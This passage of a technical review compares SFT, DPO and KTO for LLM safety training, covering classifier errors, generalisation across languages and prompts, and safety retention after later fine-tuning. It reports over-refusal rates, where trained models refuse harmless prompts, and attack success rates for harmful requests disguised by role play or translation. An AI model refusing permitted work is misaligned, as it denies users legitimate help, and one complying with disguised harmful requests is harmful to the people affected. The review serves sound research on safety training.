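The label "undesirable" was probably wrong for many of SEA-Lion's answers. Lim and colleagues do not describe filtering out harmless ones, and their classifier rated only 50.5% of the same model's answers to held-out unsafe prompts as toxic. If the training prompts were similar, nearly half of the rejected answers may have been acceptable, such as a mild reply to an insulting question. Training the model to prefer a refusal to such a reply teaches it to refuse without teaching it to tell toxic text from harmless text. Some of the rejected answers may also have been refusals.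 Those pairs would resemble the ones that lowered refusal rates in Razin and colleagues' experiments, although the two answers were probably less alike here because GPT-4o wrote one of them.

The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO and KTO, 40 times lower. Beta was 0.1, and KTO's weights for desirable and undesirable answers were both 1.

These settings suit DPO better than KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues give a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ as DPO's default for models of about this size. They recommend a rate ten times higher for KTO, although 5 × 10⁻⁷ is within the range that Hugging Face advises. The weights were also unusual for a toxicity study. The data held about two desirable answers for each undesirable one, so equal weights gave the desirable answers about twice the total weight. The range that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for general use would have required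 an undesirable weight between 1.33 and 2, and their suggestion for preventing toxicity would have required more than 2.

Lim and colleagues gave both methods the same learning rate and beta, so the comparison doesn't show each method at its best. The low learning rate could explain a weak result for KTO without SFT. In the combined runs, the preference stage had less left to change because SFT had already trained the model at a much higher rate.

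### Refusals that count as toxic

The abstract reports that the approach reduced Singlish toxicity by 99%, but that figure comes from the refusal rate. The toxicity rate, the share of answers to unsafe prompts that a classifier scored as toxic, fell by 83%, from 50.5% in the original model to 8.7% after SFT and KTO.

Most of the gap between the two figures comes from classifier error. After SFT alone, the model refused 98.5% of the unsafe prompts, yet the classifier scored 9.8% of its answers as toxic. Even if the 1.5% of answers that were not refusals were all toxic, the remaining 8.3 percentage points must be refusals, which is at least 84% of the flagged answers.

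The classifier was LionGuard, which Foo and Khoo had built at the same agency. It uses a general-purpose embedding model to turn a text into a list of numbers, then applies a simple linear classifier to them. Foo and Khoo trained it on 138,000 comments from Singaporean forums, including one notorious for misogyny and xenophobia. Three language models labelled the comments, and the version that separates safe from unsafe text was trained only on comments where all three agreed. On Singlish, LionGuard clearly beat the general tools from OpenAI, Google's Jigsaw and Meta.

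The classifier's training texts included no chatbot refusals. Its "toxic" category covers rude, disrespectful or profane text, including any use of a slur, so the classifier may well flag a refusal that repeats a slur in order to object to it. At the usual threshold, Foo and Khoo report a precision of 0.63, meaning 37% of its flags were wrong, and a recall of 0.81, meaning it caught 81% of unsafe comments. Given how rare unsafe comments were in their data, it must have flagged roughly 3% to 4% of the safe ones. It flagged at least 8.4% of the SFT model's refusals, about double that rate. People find the task hard too. When Foo and Khoo had three paid workers label each of about 12,000 comments as safe or unsafe, all three agreed on only 52.9%.

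False flags of this kind can reverse a ranking of models. In a hypothetical comparison, three models answer the same unsafe prompts, and the classifier never flags a stock refusal, always flags a refusal that repeats a slur, and flags 81% of abusive answers.

| Invented model | Abusive answers | Scored toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything, repeating the slur in 10% of its refusals | 0% | 10% |
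| Refuses everything in one stock sentence | 0% | 0% |
| Refuses 95% in a stock sentence and writes abuse for the rest | 5% | 4% |

The only model that produces abuse ranks second. In the real study, the toxicity rates after SFT and after SFT with KTO differ by 1.1 points, while false flags account for at least 8.3 points of the SFT model's rate. The 1.1-point difference may reflect only how the two models word their refusals, so it doesn't show that adding KTO made the model less toxic. The toxicity rate is more informative about large differences, such as the one between the original model and any model that refuses nearly everything.

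LionGuard also makes the opposite mistake. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) compared LionGuard with its replacement on three public collections of Singlish text, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 100 for a perfect classifier.

| Test set | LionGuard | LionGuard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| RabakBench (Singlish) | 58.4 | 88.1 |
| SGHateCheck (Singlish) | 45.5 | 98.8 |
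| Third Singlish set | 24.2 | 99.7 |
| SimpleSafetyTests (English) | 34.7 | 100.0 |

SimpleSafetyTests contains only unsafe prompts, so a low score means the classifier missed many of them. Tan and colleagues were evaluating their own product, and the test used prompts rather than a model's answers, but the gaps are too wide to dismiss. If LionGuard also missed much of the original model's toxic output, the true starting rate was above 50.5%.

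Both errors make the training look less effective than it was. If the refusal count is right and refusals are harmless, SFT alone cut toxic answers from about 50.5% to at most 1.5%, a reduction of at least 97%. So the 99% in the abstract may be close to the real reduction in harm, even though the study's own toxicity scores don't support it.

SFT accounted for nearly all of the reduction in toxicity, since a preference stage added afterwards could remove at most another 1.5 points. Reading the few answers that weren't refusals would have distinguished the strongest models better than running LionGuard on every answer.

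Lim and colleagues also report that the improvement carried over to TOXIGEN, a set of English statements about minority groups, and that the model kept its performance on standard tests of ability.

### What the safe prompts did

The clearest differences were in over-refusal. The table shows how often four of the trained models refused safe prompts.

| Training | Safe prompts in the preference stage | Over-refusal |
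|---|---|---|
| SFT, then KTO | Yes | 1.0% |
| SFT, then KTO-S (a modified KTO) | Yes | 4.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | No | 24.0% |
| SFT, then KTO without the safe prompts | No | 30.6% |

KTO's large advantage over DPO in the first and third rows came from the extra safe prompts in its training data. When Lim and colleagues trained KTO only on unsafe prompts, it did slightly worse than DPO. Its over-refusal rose by 29.6 points and ended up 6.6 points above DPO's.

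This fits how the two losses work. In a data set of unsafe prompts, every chosen or desirable answer is a refusal, and neither loss penalises a model for refusing everything. The 30.6% is direct evidence that KTO's reference point gives little protection against over-refusal. Training on good answers to safe prompts protects against it directly, because raising the probability of those answers leaves less probability for refusals.

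The comparison lacks a DPO model trained with pairs on safe prompts. The chosen answer would be the one the researchers already had, and the rejected answer would be an unnecessary refusal. For a question about where to find good chicken rice, a pair might look like this:

- Chosen: "The stalls at Maxwell Food Centre are a popular choice."
- Rejected: "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

Such refusals are easy to get. GPT-4o was already writing refusals for the unsafe prompts, and the model trained with SFT and DPO refused nearly a quarter of the safe ones, so it could have supplied thousands. These pairs would be a more direct way to teach a model not to refuse safe prompts than KTO's data, which included good answers to those prompts but no refusals of them labelled undesirable.

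With that control, DPO might have matched KTO's 1.0% or fallen short of it. A simpler control, requiring no new text, would keep DPO's pairs unchanged and add an ordinary SFT term on the safe prompts' answers. Without either control, the study can't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the data.

### The claim of higher sample efficiency

Lim and colleagues say that SFT with KTO is more sample-efficient than SFT with DPO, but they give no results at different data sizes. They base this claim on KTO's ability to learn from safe prompts with only one answer, which DPO has to leave out. Showing that one method needs fewer examples would require training both on several amounts of data and comparing how much each needs to reach the same result, much as Pham and colleagues did for random and chosen safety examples.

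That is efficient in the sense that it uses a larger share of the available data. This is an advantage when a second answer is expensive or impossible to get, but here the missing answer was a refusal, which a language model can write for almost nothing.

The count of 25,000 is also hard to interpret, because Lim and colleagues don't explain how they counted samples for DPO, which used only the unsafe prompts. The two-to-one ratio of labels suggests about equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts. Several counts would fit the description:

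| If 25,000 means | KTO trains on | DPO trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the shared pool | 37,500 labelled answers | 12,500 pairs |
| Labelled answers in the shared pool | 25,000 labelled answers | about 8,300 pairs |
| Records given to each method | 25,000 labelled answers | 25,000 pairs |

In the first two cases, both methods learn from the same unsafe prompts, and KTO gets additional text. In the third, DPO sees three times as many unsafe prompts as KTO and twice as many answers in total. If KTO gave the better result in the third case, that would be much stronger evidence of its efficiency than the same result in the other two.

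SFT needs only single good answers, so learning from them isn't unique to KTO. KTO's distinctive ability is learning from an undesirable answer without a better answer to the same prompt. The study did not test this, because every undesirable answer came with GPT-4o's refusal of the same prompt.

Another obstacle is that 25,000 samples may be far more than the task requires. SFT alone produced refusals for 98.5% of the unsafe prompts, and in earlier SFT studies on other models, a few hundred safety examples produced most of the improvement. When every strong method scores near the maximum, the results can't show even a large difference in data needs, though an experiment with 250 or 2,500 samples could have.

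### The spike in the KL estimate

KTO was less stable without SFT. Its estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model, used as the reference point z₀, rose sharply during training and then fell. This spike disappeared when Lim and colleagues ran SFT first.

A likely explanation is that KTO estimates z₀ from mismatched prompts and answers. In this data set, about a third of the answers were refusals by GPT-4o, and a refusal fits almost any unsafe prompt. As the model learns GPT-4o's way of refusing, these refusals become more likely after mismatched prompts as well as after their original ones.

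The effect can be large. Suppose a refusal has 30 tokens and training has doubled the probability of each. Its log-ratio is then 30 × ln 2, or about 20.8. If a batch of three mismatched answers contains one such refusal and the other two answers have log-ratios of zero, z₀ is 6.9. If all three are such refusals, z₀ is 20.8.

A high z₀ slows learning from any answer, good or bad, whose log-ratio is still near zero. With beta at 0.1 and z₀ at 7, the slope of KTO's value curve for such an answer is 0.22, close to its maximum of 0.25. With z₀ at 40, the slope is 0.018, so the answer moves the model only about a twelfth as much. A spike in z₀ can therefore leave the model learning mainly from the few answers that have already become much more likely, which in this data are probably refusals.

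SFT removes most of the cause because the model learns GPT-4o's phrasing before KTO begins, and the resulting model becomes the reference for KTO. The refusals are already likely under both the reference model and the model being trained, so their log-ratios stay small. Ethayarajh and colleagues predict this when SFT uses the same desirable answers as KTO. The remaining training mostly shifts probability from undesirable answers to many others, which changes the KL divergence very little.

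After SFT, the KL curve measures distance from the new reference model, which SFT has already moved away from SEA-Lion without any KL constraint. A flat curve therefore doesn't mean that the finished model is closer to SEA-Lion. Because the two curves use different reference models, comparing their heights is more useful for judging the stability of the KTO stage than for judging how much the whole procedure changed the model.

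A higher beta might also have limited the spike, although it would make the value curve flatten sooner. For a reference model that is already well tuned, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a beta above 0.1 and up to 0.5, and they used 0.25 when applying KTO directly to Llama-3 8B Instruct.

### KTO-S and its sign correction

Lim and colleagues proposed changing the loss instead. Their variant, KTO-S, multiplies the reference point by the sign of the answer's log-ratio L(y). With s equal to 1 when L(y) is positive and −1 when it is negative, the value of an answer becomes

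v = λ_D · σ(β[L(y) − s · z₀]) if the answer is desirable

v = λ_U · σ(β[s · z₀ − L(y)]) if it is undesirable

When the log-ratio is positive, KTO-S gives the same value as KTO. When it is negative, KTO-S adds z₀ for desirable answers, where KTO subtracts it, and subtracts z₀ for undesirable answers, where KTO adds it.

The correction makes sense if z₀ is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Such a penalty should pull both positive and negative log-ratios towards zero. Ordinary KTO subtracts z₀ in both cases, so a log-ratio of −2 with z₀ at 5 becomes −7, which is further from zero. KTO-S adds z₀ instead when the log-ratio is negative, which gives +3.

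But z₀ is KTO's reference point, so it should be subtracted from every outcome. An employee who expected a $1,000 bonus and instead has to pay back $200 is $1,200 worse off than she expected. The sign correction would count her as $800 better off than expected. Similarly, a refusal that has become less likely while the average answer has a log-ratio of 5 is well below the reference point, but KTO-S counts it as a gain.

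The correction also makes the loss jump where the log-ratio crosses zero. With z₀ at 5 and beta at 0.1, a desirable answer has a loss of 0.38 when its log-ratio is −0.1 and 0.62 when it is +0.1, so the loss rises even though the answer has become more likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues require that the value function in this family of losses never fall as an answer's reward rises, and KTO-S violates that condition whenever z₀ is above zero.

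The jump matters less in practice than it seems, because training follows the slope of the loss, which is never computed across the jump. Training still makes desirable answers more likely and undesirable ones less likely. No gradient passes through z₀ either, so the model can't lower its loss by increasing the KL divergence, and KTO needs no correction to prevent this. KTO-S instead changes how strongly answers with negative log-ratios move the model.

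The size of the change depends on beta. Lim and colleagues illustrate their argument with beta at 1 but trained with 0.1. For a desirable answer with a log-ratio of −2 and z₀ at 5, the two settings give very different pictures:

| Beta | KTO loss | KTO slope | KTO-S loss | KTO-S slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.0009 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 0.668 | 0.222 | 0.426 | 0.244 |

At a beta of 1, this answer has almost no influence under ordinary KTO and about 50 times as much under KTO-S. At a beta of 0.1, its influence differs by only 10% between the two. Even if a spike took z₀ to 40, the answer would have little influence under either method, since the slope would be 0.015 under KTO and 0.021 under KTO-S.

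KTO-S gives an answer with a negative log-ratio at least as much influence as KTO does. This helps when a good answer has become less likely by accident, because training pushes it back up harder. But training also keeps pushing down undesirable answers that have already become rare, which is odd for a change meant to keep the model near its reference. Lim and colleagues report more stable training with KTO-S, and changing these weights could produce that stability even if the argument for the change is mistaken.

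The sign correction can help least in the recommended procedure, because z₀ stays near zero after SFT and the two losses are identical when z₀ is exactly zero. Over-refusal nevertheless rose from 1.0% with KTO to 4.1% with KTO-S. This could be because KTO-S trains harder against SEA-Lion's own answers, many of which are probably harmless, but it could also be ordinary variation between training runs. These results give a developer who can run SFT first little reason to choose KTO-S.

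## Safety on unfamiliar prompts and refusal of harmless ones

Users send harmful prompts that no training set contains, so a model's safety depends on how well it handles new topics, wordings and languages. Studies that tested this, or how often models refuse harmless prompts, have ranked SFT, DPO and KTO differently. Few of them used the same data, starting model and tuning for each method.

### One familiar test set and two unfamiliar ones

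In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) first used SFT to teach LLaMA-7B, a base model from 2023, to follow ordinary instructions. They then trained this SFT model separately with several preference methods, each on the same mixture of 9,686 general examples and 10,796 safety pairs. The safety pairs came from PKU-SafeRLHF, and each contained one answer labelled safe and one labelled unsafe. Such pairs suit KTO because splitting each one gives two correctly labelled answers.

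The study also covered ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) and PPO (proximal policy optimization). ORPO adds a term to the SFT loss that favours the chosen answer over the rejected one, and uses no reference model. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which a separate reward model, trained on the preference pairs, scores answers generated by the model being trained.

The familiar test set had 2,465 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF's test split. The unfamiliar prompts were 700 from BeaverTails and 1,000 from DataAdvisor, another public collection of safety data. Llama-3.1-70B classified each answer as harmful or not by comparing it with a safe reference answer. The table gives the harmful response rates, which the paper calls false acceptance rates, at a low sampling temperature. At this setting, the model nearly always picks its most probable next token.

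| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF (familiar) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, no safety data | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |

DPO and KTO differed by only 2.6 points on the familiar prompts but by 34.5 points on DataAdvisor. With 1,000 prompts, chance variation in which prompts were chosen would rarely shift either DataAdvisor figure by more than 3 points, so it can't explain the gap.

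Judge errors are also an unlikely cause. The judge's harmfulness labels matched those of human annotators on 98.4% of answers, although those answers came from four other models. The judge did not penalise plain refusals either. The PPO model had a false acceptance rate of 0.4%, yet when it avoided a harmful answer to a DataAdvisor prompt, its guidance was as constructive as the reference answer's in only about 22% of cases. That share was about 56% for DPO and 17% for KTO.

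The SFT row gives results for the model that the preference methods started from. That model was trained on no safety data, while the others were trained on 10,796 safety pairs, so the table compares the preference methods with one another but doesn't show how SFT on safe answers would have performed. Janiak and colleagues suggest that ORPO's SFT term may explain its weak results on unfamiliar prompts. Testing that would require training a model with SFT on the chosen answers from the same safety pairs.

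### Harder prompts or less familiar ones

The SFT model's results also show that the three test sets differ in difficulty. The model had no safety training that could make one set of harmful prompts more familiar than another, yet its rate rose from 17.4% to 91.4% across the sets. One reason is that the researchers kept only those familiar test prompts for which both recorded answers were safe, which probably left out the most dangerous requests. The training pairs, by contrast, each included an unsafe answer.

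The paper measures generalisation by subtracting a model's rate of harmful answers on familiar prompts from its rate on unfamiliar ones. Because the unfamiliar prompts were also harder, this difference mixes the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty. A fairer measure is the share of the SFT model's harmful answers that each method removed.

| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF (familiar) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
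|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 57% | 33% | 45% |
| KTO | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| DPO | 89% | 78% | 97% |
| PPO | 65% | 69% | over 99% |

KTO and ORPO still lost part of their effect on prompts outside the training distribution, and by this measure they lost more on BeaverTails than on DataAdvisor. DPO lost some of its effect on BeaverTails and none on DataAdvisor. PPO removed a larger share of the harmful answers to unfamiliar prompts than to familiar ones.

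### A setting that held KTO back

DPO and KTO had the same starting model, training data, learning rate and number of epochs. But beta was 0.1 for DPO and 0.5 for KTO, which probably kept the KTO model closer to its reference model. A beta of 0.5 is the top of the range that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for a well-tuned reference model. The reference model here was the SFT model, which gave harmful answers to 91.4% of the DataAdvisor prompts.

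A higher beta also makes KTO stop learning from an example sooner. If training has moved the safe answer's log-ratio to +10 and the unsafe answer's to −10, and KTO's reference point is zero, the slope of KTO's value curve falls to 2.7% of its starting value with a beta of 0.5, but only to 79% with a beta of 0.1. DPO's weight on the same pair, with a beta of 0.1, falls to 24% of its starting value. The KTO model may therefore have stopped changing while it was still close to an unsafe reference model.

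The learning rate was 1 × 10⁻⁶ for both, a fifth of the rate that Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest for KTO. Janiak and colleagues describe tuning only for PPO. They adjusted its penalty to keep the KL divergence below 6 because false refusals rose steeply above that level.

### The order reverses on a second model

An appendix reports the same experiment on Qwen2, a newer model, without PPO. The next table compares the two models at a sampling temperature of 1, which gives more varied answers.

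| Training | LLaMA-7B, BeaverTails | LLaMA-7B, DataAdvisor | Qwen2, BeaverTails | Qwen2, DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, no safety data | 58.1% | 91.3% | about 60% | 83.4% |
| ORPO | 41.6% | 45.8% | 47.6% | 59.8% |
| DPO | 11.0% | 2.4% | 42.4% | 42.1% |
| KTO | 28.6% | 34.3% | 16.9% | 15.8% |

(The paper prints 0.4% for the SFT model on BeaverTails and 60.3% for one of its over-refusal rates. These two figures look swapped, because the gaps between test sets reported elsewhere in the paper imply a harmful response rate of about 60%.)

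On Qwen2, KTO was safer than DPO by 25.5 points on BeaverTails and 26.3 points on DataAdvisor. It was also safer on the familiar set, at 1.7% compared with 7.3%. The abstract's claim that PPO and DPO lead in safety therefore holds only for LLaMA-7B.

The paper lists one set of training settings, with none specific to Qwen2. If KTO's beta was also 0.5 for Qwen2, a high beta does not always make KTO less safe than DPO, and its effect must depend on the starting model. Chance in a single training run could instead have produced one of the two rankings. The paper estimates uncertainty by resampling the test prompts, which does not measure how much results vary between training runs. But gaps of 25 to 35 points in opposite directions are large for chance alone. The better loss probably depends on the model and the settings, so a ranking from one model can't be assumed to hold for another.

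### Ordinary instructions are an easy test of over-refusal

The same study measured over-refusal on three sets of ordinary instructions. At low temperature, every method refused between 0% and 2.2% of them. No model had therefore started to refuse everything, but these prompts seldom resemble dangerous ones, so the results are little guide to behaviour on borderline prompts like those in XSTest. The measured refusal rate also depends on which model acts as judge. Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o agreed on at least 98.8% of the refusal judgements they both made, while GPT-4o-mini agreed with either of them on only about half.

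For every preference method, the preference data included thousands of ordinary instructions. These probably kept refusal rates low, much as the safe prompts did for KTO in the Singlish study.

A different side effect of DPO was longer answers to harmless prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the judge found DPO's answers at least as concise as the reference answers in 32% of cases, compared with 38% for KTO, 53% for SFT and 58% for PPO.

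### Equal data in ten languages

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more even comparison, which includes SFT on safe answers, in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*. The paper mainly presents their own method, which transfers a model's refusals from English to other languages, with SFT, DPO and KTO as baselines.

The researchers took harmful prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and had GPT-4o write one safe and one harmful answer to each, in the prompt's language. They used both answers for DPO and KTO training and only the safe one for SFT. They applied every method to the same four instruction-tuned models and tried the same learning rates and batch sizes for each method. They then tested the trained models in those four languages and six others.

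GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or invalid (nonsensical or irrelevant). Unsafe and invalid answers both count as failures. The table gives the average failure rate across the ten languages on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts.

| Starting model | Before training | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 20.3% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 21.7% | 17.1% | 19.5% | 18.7% |
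| Llama-2-7B | 22.0% | 26.0% | 18.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.2% | 8.5% | 8.4% | 7.0% |

KTO had a lower average than DPO on all four models, by 0.8 to 1.8 points. On a second test, 500 translated prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, it was again lower on all four, by 0.9 to 3.5 points. Both tests used the same four pairs of trained models, so the results are not eight independent comparisons. If the two methods were equally good, KTO would still do better on all four models one time in sixteen by chance.

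Several of the gaps are also smaller than the disagreement between judges. Qin and colleagues had both GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 score the same PKU-SafeRLHF answers from Qwen-3-8B. With GPT-4o as judge, the failure rate was 18.9% for DPO and 18.0% for KTO. With GPT-5.5, the order reversed, with 14.9% for DPO and 15.7% for KTO.

The largest gap, 3.5 points on Llama-3-8B, is more reliable because three judges all found a difference of about 3 to 4 points. But almost all of the gap comes from Swahili, one of the six languages absent from training. On the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts in Swahili, the failure rate was 68.2% after DPO, 37.2% after KTO and 33.6% after SFT. In the other nine languages, the failure rate averaged about 2% for all three methods.

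This result suggests that KTO and SFT carried over better to an unfamiliar language on this model. But such transfer can be unreliable. On Llama-2-7B, SFT cut MultiJail failures to zero in English and below 1% in Chinese and Italian, but raised them from 51% to 96% in Thai and from 32% to 95% in Swahili, neither of which was in the training data. Without those two languages, SFT's average failure rate was 8.7%, compared with 14.0% for DPO and 13.1% for KTO.

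The failure rate combines harmful and invalid answers, so it doesn't show which kind caused the failures in Thai and Swahili. The researchers separated the two for their own method on Qwen-3-8B in Swahili, where 57.1% of answers were invalid and 6.7% were unsafe. They say that invalid answers are negligible for other models and languages. Still, the jump in the failure rate to 96% in Thai after training only on safe answers looks more like the model lost its command of Thai than learned to help with crimes.

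The study did not measure over-refusal, but it did test how safety training affected general ability. On MMMLU, a multilingual knowledge test with four answer choices per question, Llama-3-8B scored 48.2% before safety training, 41.5% after DPO, 33.8% after KTO and 17.7% after SFT. Guessing would give about 25%, so the SFT model must often have failed to give a usable answer, and some of those failures may have been refusals. KTO gave Llama-3-8B a better safety score than DPO did, but lowered its MMMLU score by about twice as much. On the other three models, DPO and KTO changed the MMMLU score by less than one point, while SFT lowered it by 5 to 8 points.

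When DPO and KTO had equal data and a shared search for settings, the difference between them shrank from tens of points to a few. The starting models also differed, since these four had already had safety training and LLaMA-7B had not. Still, we would expect smaller gaps if unequal settings had caused much of the difference in the study by Janiak and colleagues.

### Over-refusal under SFT and under DPO

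In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured harm, general ability and over-refusal together. They trained each of three models twice using LoRA, once with SFT and once with DPO. A safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, scored answers to harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public test set.

| Model | Training | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Over-refusal, XSTest | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
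| Llama-3-8B | None | 50.3% | 0.8% | 50.3% |
| | SFT | 17.0% | 18.8% | 45.8% |
| | DPO | 17.0% | 2.8% | 49.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 34.0% | 5.2% | 83.1% |
| | SFT | 0.6% | 28.4% | 80.5% |
| | DPO | 0.0% | 34.8% | 86.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | None | 39.6% | 0.8% | 33.4% |
| | SFT | 0.6% | 7.6% | 30.6% |
| | DPO | 16.4% | 4.8% | 34.8% |

In the Llama rows, DPO and SFT have the same harmful response rate, but DPO's over-refusal rate is 16 points lower. That gap can't be attributed to the loss or the data alone, because both differed. SFT used refusals from the LLM-LAT collection, while DPO used preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, whose safe answers need not be refusals. A model trained only on refusals would be expected to refuse more, whatever the loss.

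The pattern doesn't hold for the other two models. DPO led to more over-refusal than SFT on Qwen and less on Mistral. But DPO also left many more harmful answers on Mistral, so weaker safety training may partly explain the lower over-refusal there.

Whether SFT or DPO is safer depends on the test. Mistral was much safer after SFT than after DPO on HarmBench, but on the unsafe prompts in XSTest, which resemble the test's harmless ones, it complied with 40.0% after SFT and 26.5% after DPO. Qwen complied with 30.5% of the unsafe XSTest prompts after SFT and 1.0% after DPO, although the SFT version gave harmful answers to only 0.6% of the HarmBench prompts. SFT on this set of refusals may have taught the models to recognise blatantly harmful requests better than ones that look almost harmless.

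In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues kept the loss and data the same but trained only a random selection of neurons, less than 1% of the total. On Qwen with DPO, this cut over-refusal from 34.8% to 8.0%, and the model still gave no harmful answers on HarmBench. On Llama with SFT, it cut over-refusal from 18.8% to 2.8%, while harmful answers rose only from 17.0% to 18.9%. The method did not always work. Mistral trained this way with DPO had a harmful response rate of 37.7%. Still, how much of the model a developer trains can affect over-refusal more than the choice between SFT and DPO.

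Their own method searches the model for a small set of neurons that can produce refusals on their own and whose removal stops the model from refusing. It then trains only those neurons, rather than a random selection. With SFT on Llama, this reduced harmful answers to 5.7% and over-refusal to 1.6%. They propose that ordinary safety training damages other abilities because it also changes weights unrelated to refusal.

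The researchers also repeated some runs with four random seeds, and the standard deviation of the HarmBench rate across seeds was between 2.4 and 7.0 points. The HarmBench percentages are all consistent with a test of only 159 prompts, which adds further uncertainty. A difference of a few points between two single runs is therefore weak evidence.

The methods differed more consistently in their effects on general ability. SFT lowered the GSM8K scores of all three models by 2.6 to 4.6 points, whereas DPO lowered one by 0.8 and raised the other two. On MMLU, a knowledge test in English, SFT lowered scores by 0.5 to 2.3 points and DPO by at most 0.2. Qin and colleagues also found the largest losses of knowledge under SFT when the methods used equal data. The loss function itself therefore probably contributes, perhaps because SFT has no reference model. SFT can also improve some skills, as in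 the multilingual study, where it raised Qwen-3-8B's score on a mathematics test from 64.9% to 73.4%.

### Keeping refusals through later training

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, tested whether the choice of loss affects how much safety survives when developers later fine-tune a safe model for a harmless task. They did not include KTO, but they compared SFT, DPO and ORPO with three modified forms of SFT:

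- Conditional fine-tuning puts a label such as "safe" or "unsafe" before each prompt, so that the model ties its behaviour to the label.
- Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to some of the training prompts, so that the model learns to misbehave only on request.
- KL-regularised fine-tuning adds a penalty for moving away from the original model.

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four tasks: school mathematics (GSM8K), engineering questions, legal reasoning and cybersecurity answers. The researchers trained the model on between 25,000 and 800,000 tokens. If a mathematics problem and its solution take about 200 tokens, this is roughly 125 to 4,000 examples. They then disguised harmful requests in five general ways, such as role play and translation, and measured how often the model complied. The table gives this attack success rate, averaged over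 all the disguises and amounts of training data, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Later training | Mathematics | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5% ± 1.2 | 11.9% ± 1.8 | 12.3% ± 1.9 | 12.4% ± 1.7 |
| DPO | 9.1% ± 1.3 | 10.9% ± 1.7 | 12.3% ± 1.8 | 11.6% ± 1.7 |
| ORPO | 6.8% ± 1.0 | 11.5% ± 1.7 | 11.9% ± 1.8 | 11.5% ± 1.7 |
| Conditional | 9.5% ± 1.4 | 10.8% ± 1.7 | 12.3% ± 1.8 | 11.8% ± 1.8 |
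| Inoculation | 10.1% ± 1.4 | 12.4% ± 1.8 | 11.8% ± 1.7 | 11.2% ± 1.7 |
| KL-regularised | 11.5% ± 1.6 | 11.0% ± 1.7 | 12.0% ± 1.8 | 11.7% ± 1.7 |

SFT and DPO differ by at most 1.0 point on any task, which is within the margin of error. No method stands out on engineering, legal reasoning or cybersecurity. ORPO does better than most other methods on mathematics, though its interval slightly overlaps with SFT's.

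Averages over all budgets can hide a difference that appears only with more training. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the methods were about equally vulnerable at 25,000 to 50,000 tokens but differed at 200,000 to 400,000, with the steepest rises under SFT and DPO. They saw a similar difference at larger budgets on the legal task and in several other models. They concluded that SFT and DPO are the most vulnerable. However, this fits poorly with the mathematics column, where SFT has the second-lowest average and KL-regularised training the highest.

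The training data also differed more than the design suggests. DPO and ORPO trained on pairs whose rejected answers included unsafe ones, while SFT used only good answers. Despite this extra information about safety, DPO preserved safety no better than SFT. ORPO's advantage may come from its loss function or from the unsafe examples. Training with rejected answers that were wrong but harmless would help separate the two explanations.

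ORPO may also have kept more of the original model's safety because it learned less. At small and medium budgets, it scored lower on the mathematics task than the other methods. At 800,000 tokens, the ORPO model solved 60.0% of the problems and attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time. With inoculation prompting, the model solved 73.5% and attacks succeeded 9.3% of the time. Choosing ORPO over inoculation prompting at this budget would therefore lower accuracy by 13.5 points and the attack success rate by 0.6 points.

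Two of the paper's formulas raise further doubts. Its DPO loss compares the probabilities of the two answers directly and leaves out the reference model. If the code did the same, the experiment did not test standard DPO. The KL-regularised loss subtracts the penalty instead of adding it, which would reward the model for drifting. Both may be slips in the write-up, but if the second was also in the code, it would explain why KL regularisation, which is designed to limit change, had the highest attack success on mathematics.

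The researchers also gave the models a questionnaire on narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of harmless training, models trained with SFT, DPO or inoculation prompting endorsed these traits more often. ORPO and KL-regularised training produced no statistically significant change. The questionnaire results are weaker evidence of harm than the models' answers to harmful requests, because a questionnaire measures what a model writes about itself.

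Adding a few safety examples to the later training has had a larger effect than any difference between these losses. In the DataRx experiments, one well-chosen refusal for every 100 task examples cut attack success by more than half in all three models, although the models and attacks differed from those here. A developer deciding between SFT and DPO for a harmless task can reasonably choose whichever learns the task better and focus on selecting safety examples.

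## How much data each method needs

The Singlish study and most other comparisons of the three methods used only one amount of data, so they can't show which method needs less. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) varied both the amount and the mix of data in more than 1,000 training runs. None of its four tasks is about safety, so applying its results to harmful outputs needs justification.

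### One budget, two kinds of data

Raghavendra and colleagues imagine a developer who has a base model, a supply of prompts and enough money for a fixed number of training examples, each either an SFT answer or a preference pair. They tried budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples and gave SFT 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of each budget. With 10,000 examples and a 25% SFT share, for instance, they trained the model first on 2,500 answers and then on 7,500 pairs. They never used the same prompt in both stages.

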